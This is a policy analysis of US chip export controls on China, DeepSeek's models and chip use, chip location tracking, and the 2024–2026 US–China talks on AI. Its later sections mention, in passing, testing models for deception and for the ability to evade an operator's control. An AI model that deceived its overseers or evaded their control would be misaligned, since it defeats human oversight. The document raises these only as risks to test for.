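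Until 2025, Beijing mostly retaliated by restricting minerals that American manufacturers need. It then started turning down the chips themselves, which undermined the assumption on both sides of the American debate that China would take whatever chips Washington allowed.

### The H200: permission without many deliveries

The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100 and more than six times that of the H20, so allowing its sale to China was a large concession. President Trump announced the change in December 2025, and BIS issued the rule in January. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, buyers had to follow export compliance procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Because the chips had to enter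 the United States for testing, the government could also collect a 25 percent tariff on them. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. This was about 2 percent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason.

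Such sales are small beside Nvidia's total but large by the standards of a Chinese laboratory. At a plausible $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, almost 40 times as many as DeepSeek reported using to train V3. Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. The quarter's sales can't account for most of those 600,000, since $2.4 billion would come to only $4,000 a chip.

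Beijing caused the delay. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise. Chinese companies' purchases suggest that they wanted the H200 chips more than their government did.

### Chips for rent

The October 2023 rule forbade exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not specify whether this included renting out the chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that data centres then multiplied in Southeast Asia, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. A Chinese company could train a model in Malaysia by renting chips that it was barred from importing.

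BIS released a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Under the main test, as described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). Linked data centres count as one. The restriction still applies after the sale, so a Malaysian data centre that later takes on a large Chinese customer will need permission to serve it with chips it already owns. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

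Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The rule also covers some companies that rent remote access to chips to train models for Chinese customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

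Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users, are exempt. A Chinese shopping or video company could therefore keep renting many chips for that purpose, and BIS would have to find out whether it was also using them to train language models.

The legal basis is open to challenge. BIS says its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it this power, which seems inconsistent with its claim that it already had it. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

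China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures but did not name any. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* points out that the timing was awkward because Trump was about to meet Xi in Shenzhen and a trade truce was due to expire in January. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times, in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, that the rule was hasty and reflected "departmental power struggles" in Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives some support to his second point, as it says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

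### What DeepSeek built, and with which chips

High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent fund, bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first controls. DeepSeek then used 2,048 H800s to train V3, which it released in December 2024. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until the October 2023 rules came in.

DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.788 million chip-hours for V3's training, or about 57 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this comes to $5.576 million. The report says the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips, which would be about $61 million at $30,000 each. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. That estimate covers years of equipment used for many purposes. Neither figure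 is the cost of V3, but the $1.6 billion is a better guide to what a competitor would need to spend.

V3 saved computing power in several ways. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. It also saves memory by storing a compressed record of the text it has already read, and most of its training calculations used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

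To cope with the H800's slow links, DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the work so that chips could exchange data while they calculated. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle this traffic.

DeepSeek built R1, released in January 2025, by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. The model tried many answers to problems in subjects such as maths and programming, where a computer can check the result, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. DeepSeek compared each answer with others to the same question, which avoided the cost of training a second model to judge them. It later put the cost of this stage at $294,000 on 512 H800s, but that excludes the cost of V3.

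Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day after R1's release, as investors feared that good models might no longer need many chips. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend of falling costs, and that companies would spend the savings on training better models. Nvidia's sales since then support his view. Its quarterly revenue doubled from $57 billion to $115.8 billion in the year to October 2026.

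The new rental threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Chinese company could rent that many chips and repeat V3's final training run in about five months without exceeding the limit. The 512 chips that DeepSeek reported using for R1 would also fall below it. The rule is a much greater obstacle to laboratories that want to train today's largest models.

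DeepSeek has found it easier to use fewer Nvidia chips than to do without them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into repeated technical failures, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's to run the model. In February 2026 an unnamed US official told Reuters, without offering public evidence, that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed to be exported to China.

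V4 followed in April 2026. Its larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are used for each token. On very long texts, it needs about a quarter of the previous model's computation per token. DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on Huawei's chips and said that V4-Pro's prices should fall once Huawei's new Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume. Huawei is therefore important to DeepSeek's service, but this is little evidence of which chips trained V4. DeepSeek appears not to have published a training cost for V4 comparable to the $5.6 million it reported for V3.

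### Does a capable Chinese model show that the controls failed?

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the export controls, so their effect is hard to measure. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 disprove the strongest claim for the controls, that they would stop China from building a good model at all. The two models provide less evidence about whether DeepSeek would have built a better model, or built it sooner, without the controls.

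V3 is also a poor test of the current rules, because DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, which BIS's 2022 rules did not cover. If they had, DeepSeek might have had to rely on its older A100s, smuggled chips or much weaker hardware. V3 therefore shows mainly that the first rules had a large gap. Chips remain useful for several years, so closing a gap has little effect until a laboratory needs to replace its chips or add more.

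This makes a delayed effect plausible. Shrinking stockpiles could explain the larger lag estimates of late 2026, though there are other possible causes.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. This is useful evidence that the controls hurt DeepSeek, since he said it before the company became famous. But the head of any AI lab will always want more chips, and we can't tell from his remark how many months DeepSeek lost.

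The shortage explains some of DeepSeek's efficiency, and many people argue that it therefore helped the company. DeepSeek would not have set aside 15 percent of its processing units for communication between chips unless that communication was a serious problem. But most of its other methods are just as useful to a laboratory with plenty of chips. Suppose that a laboratory's useful computing power is its number of chips times its efficiency. An American laboratory with ten times as many chips as DeepSeek and the same efficiency has ten times the useful computing power. If DeepSeek doubles its efficiency, the ratio falls to five, but only until the American laboratory adopts the same methods, which it can do fairly quickly because DeepSeek publishes most of them.

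If DeepSeek did train a model on banned Blackwell chips, that would be a failure of enforcement, but it would also suggest that the chips were valuable enough to break the law for. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that smuggling could be either a minor problem or a major source of supply.

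Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to dismiss reports of chip smuggling. At a public Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged that computers containing restricted Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and is under investigation for suspected smuggling. Huang had briefly lost his job in November over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspect the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, but nobody has publicly proved this and China rejects the allegation.

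Two days earlier, Huang had told House committees that he did not recall or know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to the Republican summary in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Infokava's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang testifies for nearly 12 hours* reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia both deny wrongdoing. The admission establishes that some chips leaked, which few analysts doubted, but does not show how many.

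Model tests may also miss the largest effect of a chip shortage, because a company trains a model once but needs computing power every time someone uses it. In February 2025, after R1 had made it famous, DeepSeek stopped letting developers add money to their accounts because it was short of servers. With V4-Pro, it again said that limited high-end computing power restricted how many customers it could serve. A laboratory short of computing power can publish excellent test scores but still earn little from its model, run fewer agents and do fewer experiments. The shortage has not prevented mass use, since more than 700 million people in China now use generative AI, but it may have pushed companies toward smaller and cheaper models.

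Distillation complicates the comparison further. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, but it attributed only about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. DeepSeek has said that the web pages in V3's training data included text written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately distilled those models for that stage of training.

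Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, so its figures need independent confirmation. If the figures are right, some of the progress that Chinese laboratories appeared to make with few chips depended on American computing power. This would strengthen the case for better account checks and weaken any claim that Chinese laboratories could keep up alone. But distillation, or training on another model's answers, still requires a strong base model and good engineers, so it can't explain all of DeepSeek's success.

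The most serious drawback of the controls may be that, in the long run, they create a captive market for Huawei. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 chips in 2025, which is more than Kessler's maximum. The two estimates may use different units, since a 910C contains two large pieces of silicon.

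By its specifications, a 910C has about four-fifths of an H200's processing power. If Huawei met its plan, a year's output would provide less computing power than the H200s Reuters found waiting in Hong Kong. China is still some way from replacing Nvidia, but it can make enough chips for its government to risk refusing American ones.

Beijing might have supported Huawei anyway, since it wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022. But the controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to accept worse chips and immature software. Allowing H200 exports did not reverse this, which suggests the push for domestic chips no longer depends much on whether Washington tightens or relaxes the controls.

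The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers and raised their costs, especially for serving users and training the largest models. The evidence does not support a precise estimate of the delay, and the effect may have been small until late 2026, because Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until 2023 and rent better chips abroad until November 2026.

### Checking where a chip is

BIS can't enforce a ban if it doesn't know where chips go after the first sale. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would make the Commerce Department require a way to check that exported AI chips have not reached China illegally. The department could choose on-site inspections, statements by companies or signals from the chip itself.

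A timing check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server in, say, Singapore sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply took. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, and the chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so this chip can't be in China.

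A busy network can delay replies even from chips that haven't been moved, so a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has been smuggled. The check therefore needs enough servers for each chip to have one nearby. Smugglers can also disconnect a chip, so a missing reply has to lead to an inspection. Someone who manages to copy a chip's secret key could use a cheap computer near the server to send the replies while the chip itself runs in Shenzhen. Location checks also can't detect a Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip is in a permitted location.

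The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could do the tracking. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond.

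Nvidia's later actions make Foster's account easier to believe. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia announced on 30 November that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of processors for US government audits. Nobody has yet shown that a determined customer couldn't fool the software.

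Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found two weaknesses in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Inspections need only be "periodic", so a smuggler who knew the schedule could prepare for them. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the first criticism is clearly right, because announced inspections would mostly miss violations.

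Chinese officials object that a chip which reports to an American company could also spy or shut down on command. The CAC summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain possible backdoors in the H20, and cited American proposals for tracking as a reason for concern. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches. A timing check needs neither, since the chip only has to sign a number. But Foster also wants a stricter law under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate. The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect, so the chip could stop working if Washington withdrew the licence. Publishing the code for the location check, and keeping it separate from anything that can disable a chip, would answer part of the Chinese objection, but would probably not persuade Beijing to buy more American chips.

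### What Congress is deciding

Legislators from both parties want to put the Chip Security Act and two other measures into the annual defence bill. Eastland reports, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December 2026 to include all three. Neither chamber had voted on the final text by then, but the measures are likely to become law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century.

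The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months. Its provisions against remote access would also give the November rule firmer legal support. The Match Act covers chipmaking machines. The United States would first negotiate with its allies, then impose controls on foreign companies such as the Dutch firm ASML if the talks failed to produce matching restrictions. An earlier draft would have banned these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. The latest draft would let them do so with American permission.

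The Match Act could matter more than the others over a decade, because Huawei can't replace Nvidia without factories that make enough advanced chips. The act would also be costly for American allies, since ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House had worked with legislators on the measures but had not endorsed them as of early November.

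### Tighten, hold, relax or trade

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, lead the campaign to tighten the controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, supports them and argues in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the new rental rule will help protect America's lead. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that this rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Nvidia expects no loss because other customers are waiting for the same chips. If Nvidia is right, tightening the controls costs little for now. Advocates still need to show that computing power is what limits Chinese laboratories, and that Huawei and smugglers can't make up the shortfall.

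Holding the controls roughly where they are would mean keeping the ban on Blackwells, licensing older chips case by case and enforcing the rental rule. This is close to the Trump administration's position, and Kessler has made the most detailed official case for it. Stable rules would make the effects easier to measure, because researchers could compare Chinese laboratories' chip supplies before and after a known date. BIS would have to publish how many licences it grants and how many chips arrive. It would also have to catch violations, or stable rules would just give smugglers more time to adapt.

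Huang is the strongest advocate of relaxing the controls. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes his view that conceding the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country". If Nvidia kept selling there, Chinese developers who build on its software would stay dependent on an American supplier, and Huawei would have less money to catch up. The argument is sensible but depends on Chinese buyers returning, which the H200 tested almost directly. Washington allowed the chip and companies wanted it, but Beijing held up most of the deliveries. Huang could reply that the H200 was already old and that Blackwells would sell better. That may be true, but selling Blackwells would also do the most to help Chinese laboratories train larger models.

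The last option is to trade some access to chips for concessions, as in the "chips for safety" bargains that some analysts have proposed. China's commerce ministry says it wants to settle the dispute through consultation, so it may be open to a deal. But a trade only works if Beijing values what Washington is offering. Its treatment of the H200 suggests that it would concede very little for permission to buy older chips. Its protest against the rental rule suggests that it might concede more for continued access to newer ones in Malaysia or Singapore. American negotiators could test this by offering a limited number of rental licences. They could let the licences expire if China broke the agreement, whereas they couldn't take back chips already delivered to China.

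## The US–China government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks lapsed for two years and resumed in 2026 as part of trade negotiations, so the same officials would probably negotiate any deal over chips. The public record consists mostly of readouts (the summaries each government publishes after a meeting) and remarks to television interviewers.

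### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open the talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The delegations met on 14 May 2024 but produced no joint statement or specific project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

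The two sides had come for different reasons. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks, and they complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, while the CAC, the NDRC, MIIT and the science ministry, which know far more about AI, had supporting roles. Beijing seems to have treated the meeting as another way to stabilise relations with Washington, much as it had once used climate talks. It objected strongly to American chip controls and wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules, a position the Americans did not endorse.

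American specialists wanted to know how China tests dangerous models, but the Chinese diplomats they spoke to were mainly concerned with the relationship between the two countries, so neither side could give the other much of what it wanted.

Biden and Xi met for the last time that November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House announced that the two sides had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

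The commitment is narrow. Either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets, as long as a person makes the final decision. It also required little of either government, since neither is likely to have wanted a machine to make that decision. But the leaders published a sentence that later negotiators can quote and extend, which the Geneva talks had not produced.

After Donald Trump returned to office, his administration showed little interest in reviving the dialogue, and negotiations over AI were mostly about chips and computing power.

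### One dialogue with two names

Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced it, but Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent more or less confirmed it in interviews. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The scientists who met in London a month earlier had similarly asked governments to prevent AI-enabled attacks by third parties.

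The first session took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes that round's exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired it, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan.

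This was a large change from Geneva. He Lifeng is much more senior than the head of a foreign ministry department and can give orders to several ministries. But he and Bessent mainly deal with each other on tariffs, so they now have to divide their attention between AI and trade issues such as soybeans.

Trump and Xi met at the White House a few days later and agreed to set up an incident channel and continue the dialogue, with another round due by November. The two governments described the agreement differently. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It also said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Reuters reported that Beijing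 said it valued Washington's use of the term, which falls well short of adopting it. On 28 September, Guo called the talks an intergovernmental dialogue on AI and again stressed the central role of the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

The term "super intelligence" could cause practical problems because researchers usually reserve it for systems far more capable than people, whereas the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. If the two governments sign a document about "super intelligence", an American could read it as covering today's chatbots, while a Chinese official could say that no such system exists yet. A definition in both languages would solve this with almost no effort.

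The other difference is that, in Chinese accounts, the two sides are to discuss the benefits of AI as well as its risks. This gives Beijing an opening to bring up access to technology, including chips.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent set out Washington's aims for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems and warned against illusions about their differences.

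Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He added that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, says he counted this among the trip's main achievements.

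The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays Xinhua. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary contained no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

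Bessent may still be right about what Trump and Xi told each other. But they met for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the public accounts also cover Taiwan, Iran, farm purchases, narcotics and online fraud. They can hardly have negotiated the terms of a limit on military AI as well. At most, they probably agreed on a principle that their officials still have to turn into rules.

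The two halves of Bessent's sentence describe different rules. Suppose a commander approves an operation in the morning and an AI system then chooses and attacks 200 targets during the day. This would satisfy a ban on autonomous "major military actions", because a person started the operation, but it would break a rule that required a human in "any" military decision. Centrum.cz raises the same question of whether a commander must approve the whole operation or confirm each attack. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

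"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word in the Lima statement. An officer who has ten seconds to accept a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may not control it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He said China's military wants AI partly to decide faster than its opponents, which would be harder under a rule that slows its officers down. Liao also thinks experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Working out a few of these together would be a sensible first task for the two militaries.

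Beijing is willing to address military AI in written statements. In late November the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The statement seems to endorse a process without limiting what the Chinese army may do, which would make it much easier for Beijing to sign.

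Trump's remarks add to the uncertainty. He said he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He may have meant that he wants national rules and opposes international ones, but he doesn't seem to have explained.

### Did the November round take place?

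The dialogue round that the leaders had promised for November was separate from the Shenzhen summit. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article that the Chinese news organisation Caixin published five days after the summit, carried a caption that still listed the round as due in November. United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the round for 27 November and that their teams were discussing the agenda and participants.

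There seems to be no public report that the meeting took place. A postponement is fairly likely, because Chinese state media reported the September session almost immediately, though a technical meeting could happen without publicity.

The table separates what appears in both governments' accounts, or in independent descriptions of a shared position, from what only one side has reported.

| Meeting | Common ground | Reported by one side |
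|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | AI brings opportunities and serious risks; talks should continue | US: misuse of AI, including by China. China: objections to chip controls |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI | US: keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | An incident channel; a continuing dialogue; another round by November | US: both leaders adopted the term "super intelligence" |
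| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should stay in control of AI, in general terms | US: humans in military decisions; no autonomous major military actions |

Two and a half years of talks have therefore produced one specific statement about weapons and a decision to build a channel.

### Confidence without trust

Sheehan's proposal for "AI safety in parallel" fits this record well, because it doesn't need the two governments to agree on much. Sheehan thinks they probably can't reach binding, enforceable agreements for now. Washington and Beijing will make the most important decisions separately, guided by self-interest. Talks can still help each country get better at building AI safely and learn what precautions the other is taking. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume it has none, which gives them a reason to take fewer precautions themselves.

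He distinguishes confidence from trust. The Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but a long technical conversation usually reveals whether those officials have thought about it. Officials who have tested a model for a dangerous ability can explain how they drew it out, what went wrong and what result would worry them. The Americans would gain confidence that their counterparts understand the risk, but would still have to judge from China's interests whether China will act.

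This reasoning is good but incomplete, because the competence of the experts a government sends to a meeting is little evidence of what DeepSeek does before a release. China's experts are much more concerned about loss of control than its companies appear to be. American negotiators should therefore ask which developers use a given test, and what happened the last time a model failed it.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers, so it can check Chinese claims about them against its own results. Beijing can't do the same with the strongest American models, because their developers don't release the weights. If the aim is mutual awareness, Washington will have to tell Beijing more about America's closed models or accept that Chinese leaders will keep assuming the worst.

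Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. The numbers are hypothetical, and nobody can measure the tradeoff that precisely in advance, so officials will have to judge techniques by type. When direct technical exchange looks too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing general approaches to testing instead.

The Brookings proposal for a narrow exchange of technical practice rests on similar reasoning. Neither country makes its safeguards conditional on the other's, so a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs gives neither a reason to drop them. But such an exchange can't solve a problem where each side would act only if the other did. Slowing AI development is one example, since a country that slowed down alone would fall behind. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, and says that governments would then have to adapt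 quickly.

Analysts also advise both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts. In Geneva, the Chinese agencies that understood AI attended but weren't in charge. In the 2026 talks, He Lifeng and Bessent can both reach their presidents, but as an economic planner and a former fund manager, they lack the expertise to decide how to test whether a model could help someone work with pathogens. They could set the agenda and leave the detail to a standing group, with people from CAISI on the US side and from CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory on the Chinese side. The same people should attend each time, since it takes several meetings to judge how much a counterpart knows.

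### Finding subjects to discuss

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy texts and company governance documents, in their original languages, to see which risks each country's documents recognised and which ways of governing AI they favoured. It found strong or moderate overlap on several points, including concern about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of systems, and support for involving a wide range of groups in governance.

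The comparison can help find opening subjects that neither delegation will reject, but it can't show how much either government would do about them. Two countries may both write "transparency" when one means explanations for users and the other means access for regulators. Documents also go out of date, and an American text from the Biden years is a poor guide to an administration that has renamed the technology. Leaders may also agree on a subject they have published little about, if an accident would hurt them both.

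A poll of people who have sat through such meetings could fill some of these gaps, because they know things that never reach a policy document, such as which subjects make the other side stop talking. But few people have this experience, so a poll would probably be too small to rank topics reliably or to establish a difference between groups. For example, a poll might ask seven former officials and six Track II participants about a dozen topics, and find that six of the officials but only two of the others favour one of them. Even if the two groups held the same views, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten, or on roughly one of the dozen topics. Another limit is that former officials and unofficial participants don't have to defend a concession to a president.

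The most promising subject for the talks may now be what developers have to do before they release a model. Bessent named pre-release testing in his speech, and Abiri proposed the same subject to Chinese readers two weeks later. Both countries could contribute, since China has years of experience making companies register and test their chatbots, and American researchers have worked on frontier risks for longer. Because China's tests were designed largely around political content, the talks would do better to start with one dangerous ability, such as evading an operator's control.

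### Chips for safety

Some analysts want to go further and trade access to American chips for Chinese action on safety. The argument is that Beijing has little other reason to do what Washington wants. Its policymakers seem to regard the most extreme dangers as distant, but its companies say they are short of computing power, so a chip licence would give Beijing a reason to act now. The talks would also suit such a bargain, because Bessent leads them and his department helped write the November rule on renting chips.

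Sheehan rejects the link altogether. He argues that making advanced AI safe is a complicated, constantly changing problem, so it takes sustained effort from people who want to solve it. A country that does the work as a half-hearted concession will do it badly. If Chinese officials only want to bargain over chips, he says, the Americans should walk away.

A bargain could also give Beijing a reason to hold back safety measures it would otherwise have taken for its own protection, because it could trade them instead. Checking the exchange would be difficult, because it is much harder to tell whether a laboratory is seriously looking for deception in its models than to count a shipment of chips.

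These objections apply more to promises of general effort than to single acts that outsiders can observe. For example, a Chinese developer might get a licence to rent chips abroad on condition that it lets an agreed third party test its next model before release. It would be clear whether the tester had been given access. It would still be hard to stop the company from treating the test as a formality, but testers can find a dangerous ability even if the company is unenthusiastic.

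It is unclear how much China wants such a deal. Its delegation complained about chip controls in Geneva, and its ministries opposed the rental rule in November. At a conference in Shenzhen on 7 November, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, called for the two countries to cooperate on AI, manage its risks, and remove artificial barriers to exchanges in technology and education (吳, *中美AI博弈｜崔天凱指美切走大蛋糕*). He did not mention chips by name. Complaints like these show that Beijing wants the controls lifted, but not that it would agree to safety measures in return.

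Washington isn't offering a deal either. Bessent said after Shenzhen that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports, and he attributed the lack of H200 orders to China's efforts to build its own chips. For now, the case for keeping chips out of the safety talks is stronger, mainly because a failed bargain could also end the technical exchange.

### Does Beijing gain from talks that produce nothing?

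Critics such as McGuire doubt that Beijing will negotiate in good faith, and the Geneva meeting gives their view some support. It made China look like a responsible power, and China gave up nothing in return. China could also use further talks to learn about American methods, or to persuade Washington to postpone new restrictions for the sake of good relations.

The last of these would be the most damaging, but there is little sign of it so far. The Commerce Department issued its rental rule three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The rule strained the summit, but neither government cancelled the meeting or, as far as anyone has reported, withdrew from the dialogue.

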